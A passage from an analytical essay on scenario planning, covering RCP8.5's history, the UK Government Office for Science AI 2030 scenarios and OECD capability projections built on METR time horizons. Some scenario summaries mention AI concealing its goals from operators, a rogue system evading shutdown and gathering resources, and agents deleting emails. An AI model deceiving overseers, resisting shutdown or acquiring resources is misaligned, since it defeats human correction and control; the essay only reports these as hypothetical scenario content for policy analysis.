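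Older impact studies therefore keep some of their value. A study that used RCP8.5 to estimate what 3 °C of warming does to wheat harvests is still informative about a world that warm. Warming reaches 3 °C in the 2080s in the High scenario and around 2110 in the Medium scenario, so readers have to change the date and allow for farmers having had more time to adapt.

### The reaction in May 2026

On 16 May, US President Donald Trump wrote on Truth Social that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The White House amplified the post, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some on the right took the change as a sign that global warming poses no significant threat.

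Trump was mistaken about who had acted. Researchers working under the World Climate Research Programme develop these scenarios, and they treat the IPCC's comments like those of any other reviewer. The IPCC neither designs nor owns the scenarios, as it said in a statement. The confusion is understandable, because the IPCC's last two major assessments relied heavily on simulations of RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5.

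He also treated a projection as a failed forecast. The IPCC's 2013 assessment put warming at about 4.3 °C by the last two decades of the century if emissions followed RCP8.5. That estimate is conditional, so lower emissions do not make it wrong.

Trump's officials had been more accurate a year earlier. An executive order of May 2025 described RCP8.5 as a worst-case scenario based on highly unlikely assumptions about coal, and criticized agencies for presenting it as a likely outcome. Climate scientists had published both points years before. Neither point implies that climate change is harmless or that everything based on the scenario was worthless. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, claimed in its *RCP8.5* that the scenario had misinformed numerous costly regulations. Showing this would require checking, for each rule, whether the benefits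 would still exceed the costs with lower emissions.

### Was it always implausible?

Scientists and critics agree that RCP8.5 had to be dropped, but they disagree about why. Chris Smith, who co-wrote the April paper, told McSweeney and colleagues that the scenario was not implausible in 2010 and that "we've now made it an implausible future". Pielke rejects this in his post *No, RCP8.5 did not become implausible because of climate policy* (2026). The energy analyst Michael Liebreich, in *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox*, argues that the scenario should have been rejected before it was published, because China set an energy-efficiency target in 2006 that soon ended the very rapid growth of its coal power.

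The record from around 2011 does not support Liebreich's strongest claim. Global coal use had risen by nearly 50% in the previous decade, clean energy was expensive in most countries, and coal use kept rising until about 2014. A modeller could reasonably have included a future in which that growth continued. As late as 2019, informed people disagreed widely about how likely RCP8.5 was. Energy experts in one survey gave it a 5% chance, assuming no climate policy, while a study co-written by the economist William Nordhaus put the chance of exceeding it by 2100 at 35%.

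But Smith's version gives climate action too much credit if people take it to mean that the world escaped RCP8.5. Nobody can know where emissions would have gone without solar subsidies and climate laws, but Hausfather and colleagues estimate it from the average of the published no-policy baselines, which leads to about 3.5 °C of warming in 2100. By their figures, current policies lead to about 2.8 °C, so real progress accounts for a reduction of about 0.7 °C. Measuring from RCP8.5, which was never likely, would make the reduction look like 1.7 °C.

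The 0.7 °C figure is rough because it relies on an average of baselines that modellers published, which is not a forecast. Hausfather and colleagues note that their collection of baselines, published in 2022, includes some of the fall in clean energy costs, so it probably understates how high people in 2011 expected emissions to go. Climate Action Tracker, an independent group, found a somewhat larger change. Its estimate of warming under existing policies fell from 3.6 °C in 2015 to 2.6 °C in 2026.

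Pielke's distinction between policy and technology is also hard to draw, because policy helped make solar panels cheap. The US government paid for early research, Germany and Japan subsidised buyers, and China invested enormous sums in factories and installations. These measures were a mix of climate and industrial policy, and no one has a reliable way to divide the credit.

### Scenario, label and users

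RCP8.5 was defensible in 2011 as a high case. Its designers made a worse decision later, when they kept the 8.5 level in the next generation of scenarios, with even higher carbon dioxide emissions, although coal use had stopped growing and only one SSP could reach that level. The original set also needed a second pathway without climate policy, nearer the middle of the published range, to give users something else to call business as usual.

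Both of the scenario's labels were poor. "RCP8.5" does not indicate how likely the scenario is, and some people mistake the 8.5 for degrees of warming. "Business as usual" is worse, because it sounds like a prediction and has at least two meanings.

Treating RCP8.5 as a forecast became harder to excuse over time. Before 2017, researchers who needed a no-policy climate simulation had little choice but to use RCP8.5, though they could still have described it as a high case. After that, the SSPs offered lower baselines, including SSP3-7.0, which climate modellers had chosen to simulate. Anyone who still presented the highest baseline as the expected future was ignoring both the alternatives and what the scenario developers had said.

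RCP8.5 was useful as one of four pathways, but it was misleading when people used it alone, or compared it with a single low pathway and attributed the whole difference to policy. AI planners could easily make the same mistake. If the only scenario without new regulation also has the fastest capability progress, a minister who compares it with the others will overestimate the effect of regulation.

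## Choosing the uncertainties and reducing them to a few AI scenarios

People compare the scenarios in a set with one another, so the set can mislead them even when every scenario is plausible. This makes it important which factors the writers vary and which combinations they keep. The UK's Government Office for Science made these choices for AI in 2023 and again in 2026, and has published enough about its method for outsiders to check part of the work.

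### From 27 questions to 13 candidates

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote its first set of scenarios quickly to inform the AI Safety Summit in the UK in November 2023. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes the method. Staff used desk research and expert workshops to list 27 open questions about AI in 2030, such as whether systems would improve themselves and whether chips would run short. They grouped these into five critical uncertainties, meaning factors that greatly affect the outcome but whose course is unknown. The five were capability, access to AI systems, safety, use and global cooperation.

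They kept some developments off the list because they considered them fairly certain: the most capable models would keep improving for a few years, a handful of companies would stay at or near the front, and AI would make existing harms such as disinformation worse. These developments are in the background of every scenario, much like the predetermined elements that Wack looked for at Shell.

For each critical uncertainty, staff described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. At the low end of capability, AI improves gradually and answers requests under human supervision. At the high end, it acts without human input, improves itself and can set its own goals. Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties give 32 combinations. GO-Science admits that this either-or choice is unrealistic. It used the extremes only to narrow down the combinations, then restored the detail.

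Staff used general morphological analysis, a technique for problems with many hard-to-quantify factors, to remove combinations that made no sense. The astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed it in the mid-twentieth century. Analysts list the states that each factor could take, then compare each state with every state of the other factors. If two states cannot occur together, they strike out every combination that contains both. With five factors and two states each, there are 40 pairs to judge, and ruling out any one of them removes eight of the 32 combinations. The technique saves more work on larger problems. Six factors with five states each have 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs.

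The check removed 19 combinations and left 13, and experts then voted to help choose the final five. GO-Science's account of its method does not list the 13 or the pairs that failed, so outsiders cannot repeat the elimination. The number removed still shows how much the factors depend on one another. If they were fully independent, any outcome on one could occur with any outcome on the others, and the check would have removed nothing.

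### One consistency check by hand

The 2026 edition gives enough detail to work through two factors, adoption (the office's word for deployment) and labour displacement. When adoption is low, people use AI regularly, but mostly for certain tasks and with tight limits on its autonomy. When displacement is low, AI mainly helps workers and creates many new roles, while at the high level it replaces large numbers of workers.

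| | Low displacement | High displacement |
|---|---|---|
| **Low adoption** | Consistent: few firms let AI do whole jobs | Doubtful: AI replaces many workers although most firms restrict it |
| **High adoption** | Consistent if AI mainly helps people do their jobs | Consistent if AI mainly does the jobs itself |

Only the pairing of low adoption with high displacement looks inconsistent. The Government Office for Science writes that significant displacement would require higher adoption, but adds that uneven adoption could still displace many people. For example, call centres might dismiss most of their staff while hospitals and schools hardly changed. An analyst therefore has to decide whether "high displacement" means heavy job losses in a few trades or across the economy. If it means losses across the economy, the pairing can be ruled out, which would remove 16 of the 64 combinations of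 six factors with two outcomes each.

The 2023 set came close to this mistake. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, businesses automate jobs and the public turns against AI, but the scenario scored 3 out of 5 for use. The office gave the scenario's 2026 successor a 5, because many firms would have to adopt AI before job losses became widespread. The original check probably missed the problem because it treated jobs as part of use, and the office has since separated the two.

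Other pairs are unusual but consistent. In 2023, the experts thought high capability fitted best with tightly controlled access, because achieving it would probably take a big company's data and computing power. They matched low capability with open access, since smaller developers could catch up with leaders who had slowed down. Two of the five chosen scenarios reverse these pairings. Unpredictable Advanced AI combines high capability with open access (both score 5), and AI Disappoints combines low capability with tightly controlled access (both score 1).

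To explain how the Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario could arise, GO-Science imagined open-source developers linking several narrow systems into powerful agents, using less computing power than the big laboratories. The story is reasonable, but it also suggests that the check was fairly easy to pass, since a combination could qualify as long as somebody could think of a cause for it.

Checking pairs also misses conflicts that involve three factors. High capability is compatible with low displacement if few firms use AI, and high adoption is compatible with low displacement if the AI is too weak to do whole jobs. But if very capable AI is used almost everywhere, writers have to explain why most people still have their jobs. In Augmented Growth, one of the 2026 scenarios, laws, social preferences and a shortage of computing power keep humans involved in most tasks.

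### The 2026 scenarios and their scores

The office revised the set in June 2026 with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The office now uses six critical uncertainties and scores each from 1 to 5. The scale covers the range the office considers plausible for 2030, so a capability score of 1 still means AI substantially better than today's, and a security score of 5 still allows some malicious use.

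The Government Office for Science groups its five scenarios into three capability trajectories, described in an annex. AI progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and accelerates dramatically in Take-Off. In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but humans stay involved and the economy booms. AI is equally capable in Transformation Economy, but two American companies dominate the market, firms automate whole jobs, and British unemployment rises to recession levels. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the leading system conceals goals of its own while governments are busy with an arms race.

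| Set | Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | – | 1 |
| 2023 | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | – | 1 |
| 2023 | AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | – | 2 |
| 2023 | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | – | 2 |
| 2023 | AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | – | 3 |
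| 2026 | Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2026 | Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2026 | Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 2026 | Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2026 | Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score is good on security and cooperation but bad on displacement. The column headings are from 2026, and scores from the two years are only roughly comparable because the office changed its scales.

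The 2026 scores in the table come from the headings of the scenario text and mostly agree with the charts. The office's written descriptions of the charts put security in Slow Burn at around 5 and displacement just above 0, although the headings give 4 and 1 and the scale has no zero. They put cooperation in Augmented Growth at around 4, while the heading gives 5. A list of changes since 2023 also gives Slow Burn an access score of 2 instead of 3. These inconsistencies do not alter the stories, but they are a reason not to do precise arithmetic with the scores.

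Every factor in the 2026 set ranges from 1 to 5, an improvement on 2023, when cooperation never scored above 3. However, the scenarios leave gaps in the combinations of scores they cover. Take-Off is the only scenario with a capability score above 3, and it also has the lowest scores for security and cooperation. An official who compares it with Slow Burn cannot tell how much of the danger comes from powerful AI and how much from the arms race. A sixth scenario with capability at 5 and cooperation at 4 would help separate the two. Such a scenario would not be far-fetched, since the office concedes that very capable AI could bring countries together as well as drive them apart.

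### Equal capability, unequal harm

Slow Burn and Open Frontier describe AI's abilities in 2030 in nearly the same way. In both, AI writes almost all code and outperforms experts in fields such as cybersecurity, but it struggles with open-ended work and still needs occasional human help. Yet security scores 4 in Slow Burn and 2 in Open Frontier.

In the Slow Burn scenario, AI progress slows because developers run short of computing power and specialised data, and current designs reach their limits. AI agents sometimes surprise their operators by deleting emails, and fake media damages trust in elections, but defenders generally keep pace with attackers.

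In Open Frontier, geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Computing power becomes scarce, so firms switch to cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Users can easily remove the models' safeguards, and authorities find it harder to monitor how people use them. States and criminal groups run automated cyber campaigns that last for weeks. Occasionally a rogue system evades shutdown and gathers resources for itself.

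Who can get hold of a model and how well defenders use AI can matter more than how capable the best model is. A planner who looked only at capability would expect similar harm in both scenarios, and more harm in Transformation Economy, where AI is far more capable but security scores 4.

These scenarios illustrate an argument but are not evidence for it, because the office wrote both the stories and the scores. Slow Burn and Open Frontier also differ in all five of the other factors, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of open models. In Open Frontier, for example, international tension would probably lead to more cyberattacks whatever models people used.

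Open Frontier is also slightly implausible. Its AI needs intermittent human help with its work, yet is supposed to be able to coordinate vast numbers of copies of itself and evade shutdown. This combination is possible, since a system could be excellent at hacking and poor at strategy, but a critic could reasonably say that the scenario requires more capability than a score of 1 allows.

### Leaving out the UK government

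Both sets assume that the UK government does not intervene. To judge whether a licensing law for AI would help, an official needs scenarios without such a law as a baseline. Climate modellers leave climate damage out of their scenarios for a similar reason.

The assumption is a considerable weakness, because GO-Science itself wrote in the first report that "it is implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing" before 2030. Each scenario therefore contains at least one assumption that GO-Science rejects.

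The assumption also made the first set pessimistic. Most of the experts thought that policy would be needed to manage the risks and secure the benefits, so GO-Science left out every largely favourable future. It then commissioned a study in which members of the public discussed the five scenarios. Participants found risks easier to imagine than opportunities, as would be expected when all five scenarios described difficult futures.

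In 2026 the Government Office for Science added the Augmented Growth scenario for balance, but it is hard to reconcile with the rule. In this scenario, the EU and the Five Eyes nations have established shared safety standards for the most capable systems. The UK belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so the British government has evidently helped establish them. AI has also transformed public services, which could hardly happen without decisions by ministers.

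Transformation Economy has the opposite problem. Unemployment is at recession levels, there are large protests, and AI is the decisive political issue, yet no British government responds. Other governments can act in the scenarios. In Take-Off, for example, the leading American companies join a public-private partnership, and China fully nationalises its AI sector. A minister who tests a retraining scheme against Transformation Economy will probably overestimate its benefit, because job losses on that scale would have forced some government response even without her scheme.

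### Grids and stories

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) uses a much simpler method. It combines two uncertainties, the pace of AI progress and how well prepared workers are, to get four futures: Supercharged Progress, the Age of Displacement, the Co-Pilot Economy and Stalled Progress. Because it keeps all four combinations, nobody has to vote on which futures to include, and readers can easily see why each one is there.

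But a two-axis grid separates scenarios by only two factors, so it can hide large differences between them. On a grid of AI progress and job losses, for example, the British scenarios Transformation Economy and Take-Off would share a corner, since AI advances rapidly and replaces many workers in both. In Transformation Economy, however, AI systems generally do what their operators intend, while in Take-Off the leading system deceives its operators. A defence ministry could not ignore this difference, though an employment ministry might be able to.

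A grid also gives all four scenarios equal space, even if one is much less likely than the others. The consistency check in the British method at least makes writers ask whether a combination makes sense.

The Centre for Future Generations wrote five scenarios: Plateau, Big AI, Arms Race, Diplomacy and Take-Off. A different development dominates each one, such as a technical slowdown, corporate power or rivalry between states. Unlike a row of scores, this approach can show how one event leads to another.

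Its weakness is that dominant developments can coincide. In Open Frontier, AI progress slows partly because of conflict between states, so the scenario has elements of both a plateau and an arms race. Readers who treat these as separate futures may not consider what happens when they occur together. The Centre's approach to policy also differs from the British one. Its Diplomacy scenario already includes government action, so it can show what cooperation might look like, but officials cannot use it as a neutral background for testing whether to pursue cooperation.

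All three methods tend to miss slow social change. The British office acknowledges that none of its six factors explicitly covers effects such as loneliness, inequality or job quality, although the scenario text mentions these effects. It also warns that shortages of energy and computing power could be a significant constraint in many futures.

### How much a vote for diversity can support

GO-Science wanted five scenarios that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting", rather than the five that were most likely or best covered the range. All 13 candidates had passed the consistency check, so GO-Science dropped eight that it had not found particularly implausible. There are 1,287 ways to choose five scenarios from 13, and another group of experts might well have chosen differently.

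Diversity is also hard to vote for because it depends on the whole set. If each expert picks the scenarios she finds most striking, the chosen scenarios may resemble one another. GO-Science does not explain whether people voted on single scenarios or on groups of five. Two of the chosen scenarios did overlap, so the office later merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge.

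Moderate futures are also less likely to be included. All ten scenarios in the two sets have at least one score of 1 or 5, partly because the method begins with extremes. Neither set has a future in which everything turns out moderately, although many officials might see that as a natural starting point.

The 2026 scenarios build on these choices. The Government Office for Science says it used the same methodology, but it describes the elimination and the vote only for the original scenarios. It rewrote four of the old themes and replaced the fifth.

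The vote does little to weaken the office's own claims. The office presents the ends of each scale as the limits of what is plausible by 2030. This claim depends on the evidence for each factor, which the office rewrote in 2026 with expert workshops and peer review. The office also states that the scenarios are not exhaustive and that the real future will mix elements of several. However, the vote does not support the stronger claim that the five scenarios cover the plausible combinations of factors, so a department whose policy works in all five should not assume that it would work in the eight that were dropped.

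The range of scenarios has also changed. In 2023, GO-Science treated superintelligence, arising from AI that repeatedly improves itself, as a "wildcard" that was possible but not likely by 2030, and kept it out of the main scenarios. Take-Off now includes something close to it. Departments could more easily notice such omissions if the office published the combinations it rejected, with a sentence on why it dropped each one.

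## Putting numbers on AI capability in each scenario

The British capability scores depend on how the writers judged each scenario. Hobbs and colleagues tried to be more exact in their February 2026 OECD paper. They gave each of their four scenarios two sets of figures for 2030: scores for nine human abilities, and the length of task that AI could complete. Anyone can repeat the calculation behind the task lengths and check how much the numbers add to the scenarios.

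### Four scenarios and nine abilities

In Progress Stalls, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They are easier to use but still need detailed prompts and lose track of longer tasks. In Progress Slows, AI is a useful assistant for clearly defined computer work, and people review its important decisions. In Progress Continues, people set a general direction for digital work and AI works within it, often with high autonomy. In Progress Accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive work and can revise its own strategic goals. The paper gives no probabilities for the four scenarios.

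Hobbs and colleagues pair each scenario with a historical precedent. Airliners got faster between 1930 and 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots. Antibiotic discoveries slowed after the 1960s, once researchers had found the easy ones. Computer chips doubled in power roughly every two years for five decades. The cost of DNA sequencing fell at an increasing rate between 2000 and 2020, as new methods replaced old ones. These examples show that technologies can follow all four kinds of curve, but they don't help anyone choose between them, because a steep rise can come shortly before a plateau, as it did with airliner speeds in 1955.

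The nine abilities come from the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in a trial version in mid-2025. A network of AI researchers, psychologists and other experts developed the scales. Level 5 on each scale is roughly human performance, and the best systems of late 2024 reached level 2 or 3 on all of them.

| Ability | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
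| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Metacognition here means a system's ability to check its own reasoning and know what it does not know.

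The scores for 2030 are hypothetical, as the paper states under each table, and no formula produces them. They are also ranks, so the step from 2 to 3 may not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5, and an average of the nine scores would mean little. Whole numbers also hide some differences. For example, Slows and Continues have the same scores for language and social interaction, although the text describes noticeably better systems in Continues.

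The starting point is also slightly out of date. The scores describe AI in late 2024, but the paper measures each scenario's change "from 2025". The Stalls scenario therefore uses late-2024 scores, even though it describes capability levelling off soon after 2025. Either progress during 2025 was too small to raise a score by a whole level, or the baseline misses it.

The indicators are most useful for describing uneven progress. The four main scenarios assume that different abilities keep improving at roughly their current relative rates. Because that may not happen, each scenario has two variants. In Forgetful AI, a variant of Continues, developers fail to give systems a good memory. Memory scores 3 instead of 4, and problem solving and social interaction are also a level lower because both depend on memory. In Digital-Only AI, robots remain at level 2 while language and reasoning reach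 4. A hospital manager would plan quite differently for these two futures but could not distinguish them using a single capability score.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Hobbs and colleagues used METR's time horizons for the task lengths. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long a human expert takes on each of a set of tasks, then has an AI agent attempt the same tasks. It fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results, which gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the curve uses the logarithm of the human time, so going from one hour to two counts for as much as going from ten hours to twenty.

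METR estimated a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The OECD paper's table of inputs lists 137 minutes, but its text gives 217, apparently because somebody ran the hours and minutes together. Repeating the calculation with the figure in the text would raise every later result by 58%.

METR has also estimated horizons for other kinds of task, and Hobbs and colleagues extended seven trends to mid-2030. The table gives their starting values and reported results.

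| Type of task | Horizon at the start | Doubling time | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD-level science questions | 741 min | 2.5 months | 1 day | >1 month | 1 month | >1 month |
| Mathematics problems | 119 min | 2.9 months | 3 hours | 17 days | >1 month | >1 month |
| Software engineering | 137 min | 7 months | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | >1 month |
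| Autonomous driving | 93 min | 20 months | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day | 1 day |
| Using a computer | 1.8 min | 4 months | 3 min | 3 hours | >1 month | >1 month |
| Navigating websites | 2.5 min | 5 months | 4 min | 1 hour | 14 days | >1 month |
| Simulated robotics | 1.8 min | 6 months | 3 min | 1 hour | 2 days | >1 month |

The horizon printed for science questions is longer in the "Slows" scenario than in the "Continues" scenario. This must be a mistake, because a trend cannot reach a longer horizon by slowing down.

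### From a doubling time to a figure for 2030

The scenarios differ in how the doubling time changes. In Stalls, the horizon doubles once more and then stops growing. In Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. In Continues, the doubling time stays at its current value. In Accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

Let T be the length of the first doubling, and r the ratio between each doubling time and the previous one. Then r is 1.3 in Slows, 1 in Continues and 0.9 in Accelerates. The first doubling takes T months, the second rT, the third r²T, and so on. The time needed for n doublings is the sum

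t = T + rT + r²T + … + rⁿ⁻¹T

Multiplying by r moves every term along by one place:

rt = rT + r²T + r³T + … + rⁿT

Subtracting the first line from the second cancels everything except the two ends and leaves rt − t = rⁿT − T. Dividing by r − 1 gives

t = T(rⁿ − 1)/(r − 1)

If r is exactly 1, the formula divides by zero, but then every doubling takes T months and t is simply nT.

To find a horizon for 2030, a planner sets t to the time available, solves for n, and doubles the starting horizon n times. For software, the starting horizon is 137 minutes, the first doubling takes 7 months, and t is 60 months, from mid-2025 to mid-2030. In the Slows scenario, rⁿ must equal 1 + 60 × 0.3/7, or about 3.57, so n is about 4.85. Doubling 137 minutes 4.85 times gives about 3,960 minutes, or 66 hours.

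| Scenario | Doublings in 60 months | Horizon from the formula | Same figure in 24-hour days | Printed in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 1 | 4.6 hours | 0.2 | 4 hours |
| Slows | 4.85 | 66 hours | 2.7 | 2 days |
| Continues | 8.57 | 869 hours | 36 | 24 days |
| Accelerates | 18.5 | about 830,000 hours | about 35,000 | >1 month |

The first two printed figures are lower because the paper seems to round down. Its horizon for mathematics in Stalls is twice 119 minutes, or 3 hours 58 minutes, but the paper prints it as 3 hours.

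Rounding doesn't explain why the paper gives 24 days instead of 36. Eight doublings would give 24 days and take 56 months, which is about the time from October 2025, when the paper's evidence ends, to mid-2030. The projection may therefore start in October 2025. The same span gives 2.4 days for Slows, which also rounds down to 2. This explanation is a guess, and it does not fit every row, because the printed 14 days for navigating websites would take about 65 months.

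Moving the start date by four months therefore changes the Continues figure by half. It can also make two scenarios look the same, because Hobbs and colleagues print anything longer than a month as ">1 month". With a 60-month span, software in Continues would pass that limit, and its entry would be identical to the one for Accelerates.

The units are a bigger problem. The paper converts minutes into days of 24 hours and defines a month as 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours. But METR measures working time, and a full-time worker works perhaps 170 hours a month. The "2 days" in Slows is more than a week of full-time work, and the "24 days" in Continues is about 585 hours, or more than three months. An official who reads these as working days will think the tasks are much shorter than the calculation implies.

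Stalls has a different weakness, which is its low ceiling of 4.6 hours. That is only one doubling above the starting point, and the Government Office for Science cites a horizon of 12 hours for February 2026, already above the ceiling.

### When each doubling is shorter than the last

When r is below 1, as in Accelerates, the formula has the odd consequence that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Because rⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, the total time can never exceed T/(1 − r). With T at 7 months and r at 0.9, that limit is 70 months, or just under six years.

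After 60 months the horizon is about 830,000 hours, or more than 400 years of one person's full-time work. After 69 months it is about 1.5 billion years of work, and at 70 months, in the summer of 2031, the formula has no finite answer. Nothing in computing or economics supports this result, which follows from assuming that each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the last, however short the doublings become. A real acceleration would eventually be limited by the time it takes to build data centres and to train and test models.

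Hobbs and colleagues avoid this by stopping at one month, because they assume that the time horizon "breaks down as a useful indicator" beyond that. This is sensible, since work that takes one person many months is seldom a single task. Teams divide it up, the aims change along the way, and few organisations would pay several experts to repeat a four-month project just to time them. But the limit makes the time horizon of little use in describing Accelerates, the scenario in which capability rises most. For six of the seven types of task, the time horizon in that scenario is given only as "more than a month". The scenario's description of AI that matches people at nearly everything comes from expert judgement and the nine indicators.

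The paper calls the 10% speed-up "relatively arbitrary" and gives arrival dates for the Accelerates scenario under other values: 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster, 2034 at 3%, and 2037 with no speed-up. It does not specify which task length counts as arrival, so the next table covers two possible lengths, starting from October 2025.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Year given in the paper | Year the horizon reaches one 730-hour month | Year of the 20th doubling |
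|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |
| 10% | 2030 (the scenario itself) | 2029 | 2030 |
| 3% | 2034 | 2030 | 2034 |
| 0% | 2037 | 2030 | 2037 |

The one-month limit does not reproduce the paper's years. Without any speed-up, software reaches that limit in 2030. Starting from GPT-5's 26-minute horizon at an 80% success rate delays this only until around the end of 2031. About 20 doublings fit all the dates, and the 10% curve has made roughly that many by late 2030. The stated inputs therefore reproduce 2027, 2034 and 2037 only if the limit is a task of about 2.4 million hours, or 1,200 years of full-time work, but the same annex assumes that the measure stops being useful after a month.

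These dates depend heavily on the speed-up per doubling, which nobody can estimate. With a speed-up of 3%, the horizon in mid-2030 is about 2,000 hours, or one year of work. With 10%, it is more than four centuries of work. No evidence in the paper favours either rate. It would be more honest to present Accelerates as a story about AI helping to build better AI, without the curve.

The first doubling time matters nearly as much. METR wrote in its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) that AI's autonomous abilities may have recently advanced faster than the long-term trend. With a constant doubling time of 5 months, the Continues scenario reaches about 9,400 hours in mid-2030, almost 11 times as much as with 7 months.

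### Software tasks and a 50% success rate

The most common complaint about time horizons is that they mainly describe software. The OECD paper partly answers this by including six other types of task, but its results seem to strengthen the complaint. At the start, AI could handle science questions that take an expert 12 hours, but only computer-use tasks that take a person less than 2 minutes. Doubling times range from 2.5 to 20 months. No single number can describe such uneven capabilities, and the software figure would give a planner at a transport ministry a very poor idea of what self-driving lorries can do.

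Some of the other trends are also hard to interpret. A horizon of more than a month for PhD-level science questions is odd because exam questions do not take experts a month to answer. The trend line has passed the longest questions of this kind, so no real questions correspond to that horizon.

Even within software, most tests favour tasks with a clear goal and an answer that a computer can check. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of benchmarks that tests usually leave out work that is ambiguous, whose quality is hard to judge, or that changes as people respond to it. Civil servants spend much of their week on such work. Developers can also train AI more easily on tasks with checkable answers, so the measured abilities may improve faster than the rest.

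Another difficulty is that the 50% success rate is enough for some purposes but not others. When tests can show whether a program works, a firm can let AI try four times and keep a version that passes. A benefits office that sends out letters without reviewing them can't use a system that fails half the time.

The paper says that AI in the Continues scenario completes month-long tasks "with high reliability", but the horizon printed beneath that description is for a 50% success rate. GPT-5's 80% horizon was about a fifth of its 50% horizon. If the 80% horizon also doubles every 7 months, it reaches about 165 hours after 60 months, almost exactly one month of full-time work. The 80% horizon in working hours therefore fits the description better than the printed figure.

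Time horizons are much shorter when a higher success rate is required. A logistic curve that passes through 137 minutes at 50% and 26 minutes at 80% reaches 99% at tasks of about half a minute. That exact figure is unreliable because it lies far out on a fitted curve, but it shows that an AI system with a long time horizon can still make frequent mistakes on short tasks.

The measurements themselves are also uncertain. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. If the starting value in Continues were that uncertain, the result for mid-2030 would range from about 480 to 2,200 hours, before accounting for uncertainty in the doubling time.

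Long tasks are also scarce. METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of them take people at least eight hours, up from 14. A forecast of 869-hour tasks extends to about a hundred times the eight hours at which METR starts to call a task long.

Hobbs and colleagues based the OECD scenarios mainly on capability trends, published research and interviews with experts. They describe the extrapolation as one input among many and call its exact projections illustrative. This is a fair response to anyone who treats "24 days" as a forecast, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why the scenarios include numbers at all.

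The best reason to put numbers on a scenario is that they expose its assumptions. A critic can recalculate and dispute "each doubling takes 30% longer", whereas "progress slows" could mean almost anything. The numbers for Slows and Continues expose the assumptions reasonably well, but they would be clearer if the paper printed working hours, gave the start date and included an 80% horizon wherever the data allow.

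### Describing capability in words

In 2026, the Government Office for Science instead described its three capability trajectories in prose, in an annex that gives only rough task lengths. In the first, AI completes tasks in fields such as software and cybersecurity that would take an experienced person "days", and it works about as well as a competent human assistant on clearly defined jobs. In the second, the tasks could take a person a month or longer, and people mainly provide high-level direction. AI also does a large share of AI research, though with diminishing returns as computing power and good data run short. In the third, which belongs to the Take-Off scenario, AI learns continuously, rarely makes errors and can pursue goals over any length of time.

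The office treats METR's data as one of many sources and says its high-capability scenarios are not a simple extrapolation from any benchmark. Because it makes no calculation, it can describe AI that is better than people at everything without needing infinite doublings.

Prose descriptions also cover what a time horizon leaves out, such as whether a system learns from experience, how often it needs help and whether it can work with colleagues over email. Officials can use these details directly. For example, a manager who reads that AI needs "intermittent human intervention" knows she will have to keep some of her staff, but she could not learn this from a time horizon of 66 hours.

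Descriptions like these are vague. "Days" could mean two or ten, and "most cognitive tasks" depends on how one divides thinking into tasks. Two well-informed officials could look at the same system in 2029 and disagree about which trajectory had come true. A measured horizon might not settle the disagreement, but it would give them a specific figure to discuss.

The British trajectories line up fairly well with Slows, Continues and Accelerates. None matches Stalls, since even the slowest assumes further progress. The agreement on the other three is not independent confirmation. Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's first-named author, was among the outside experts who reviewed or advised on the British report, and the OECD team interviewed a member of the UK's AI Security Institute, which helped produce that report. The two documents also describe robots in their fastest scenarios in nearly identical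 words.

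## Treating deployment separately from capability

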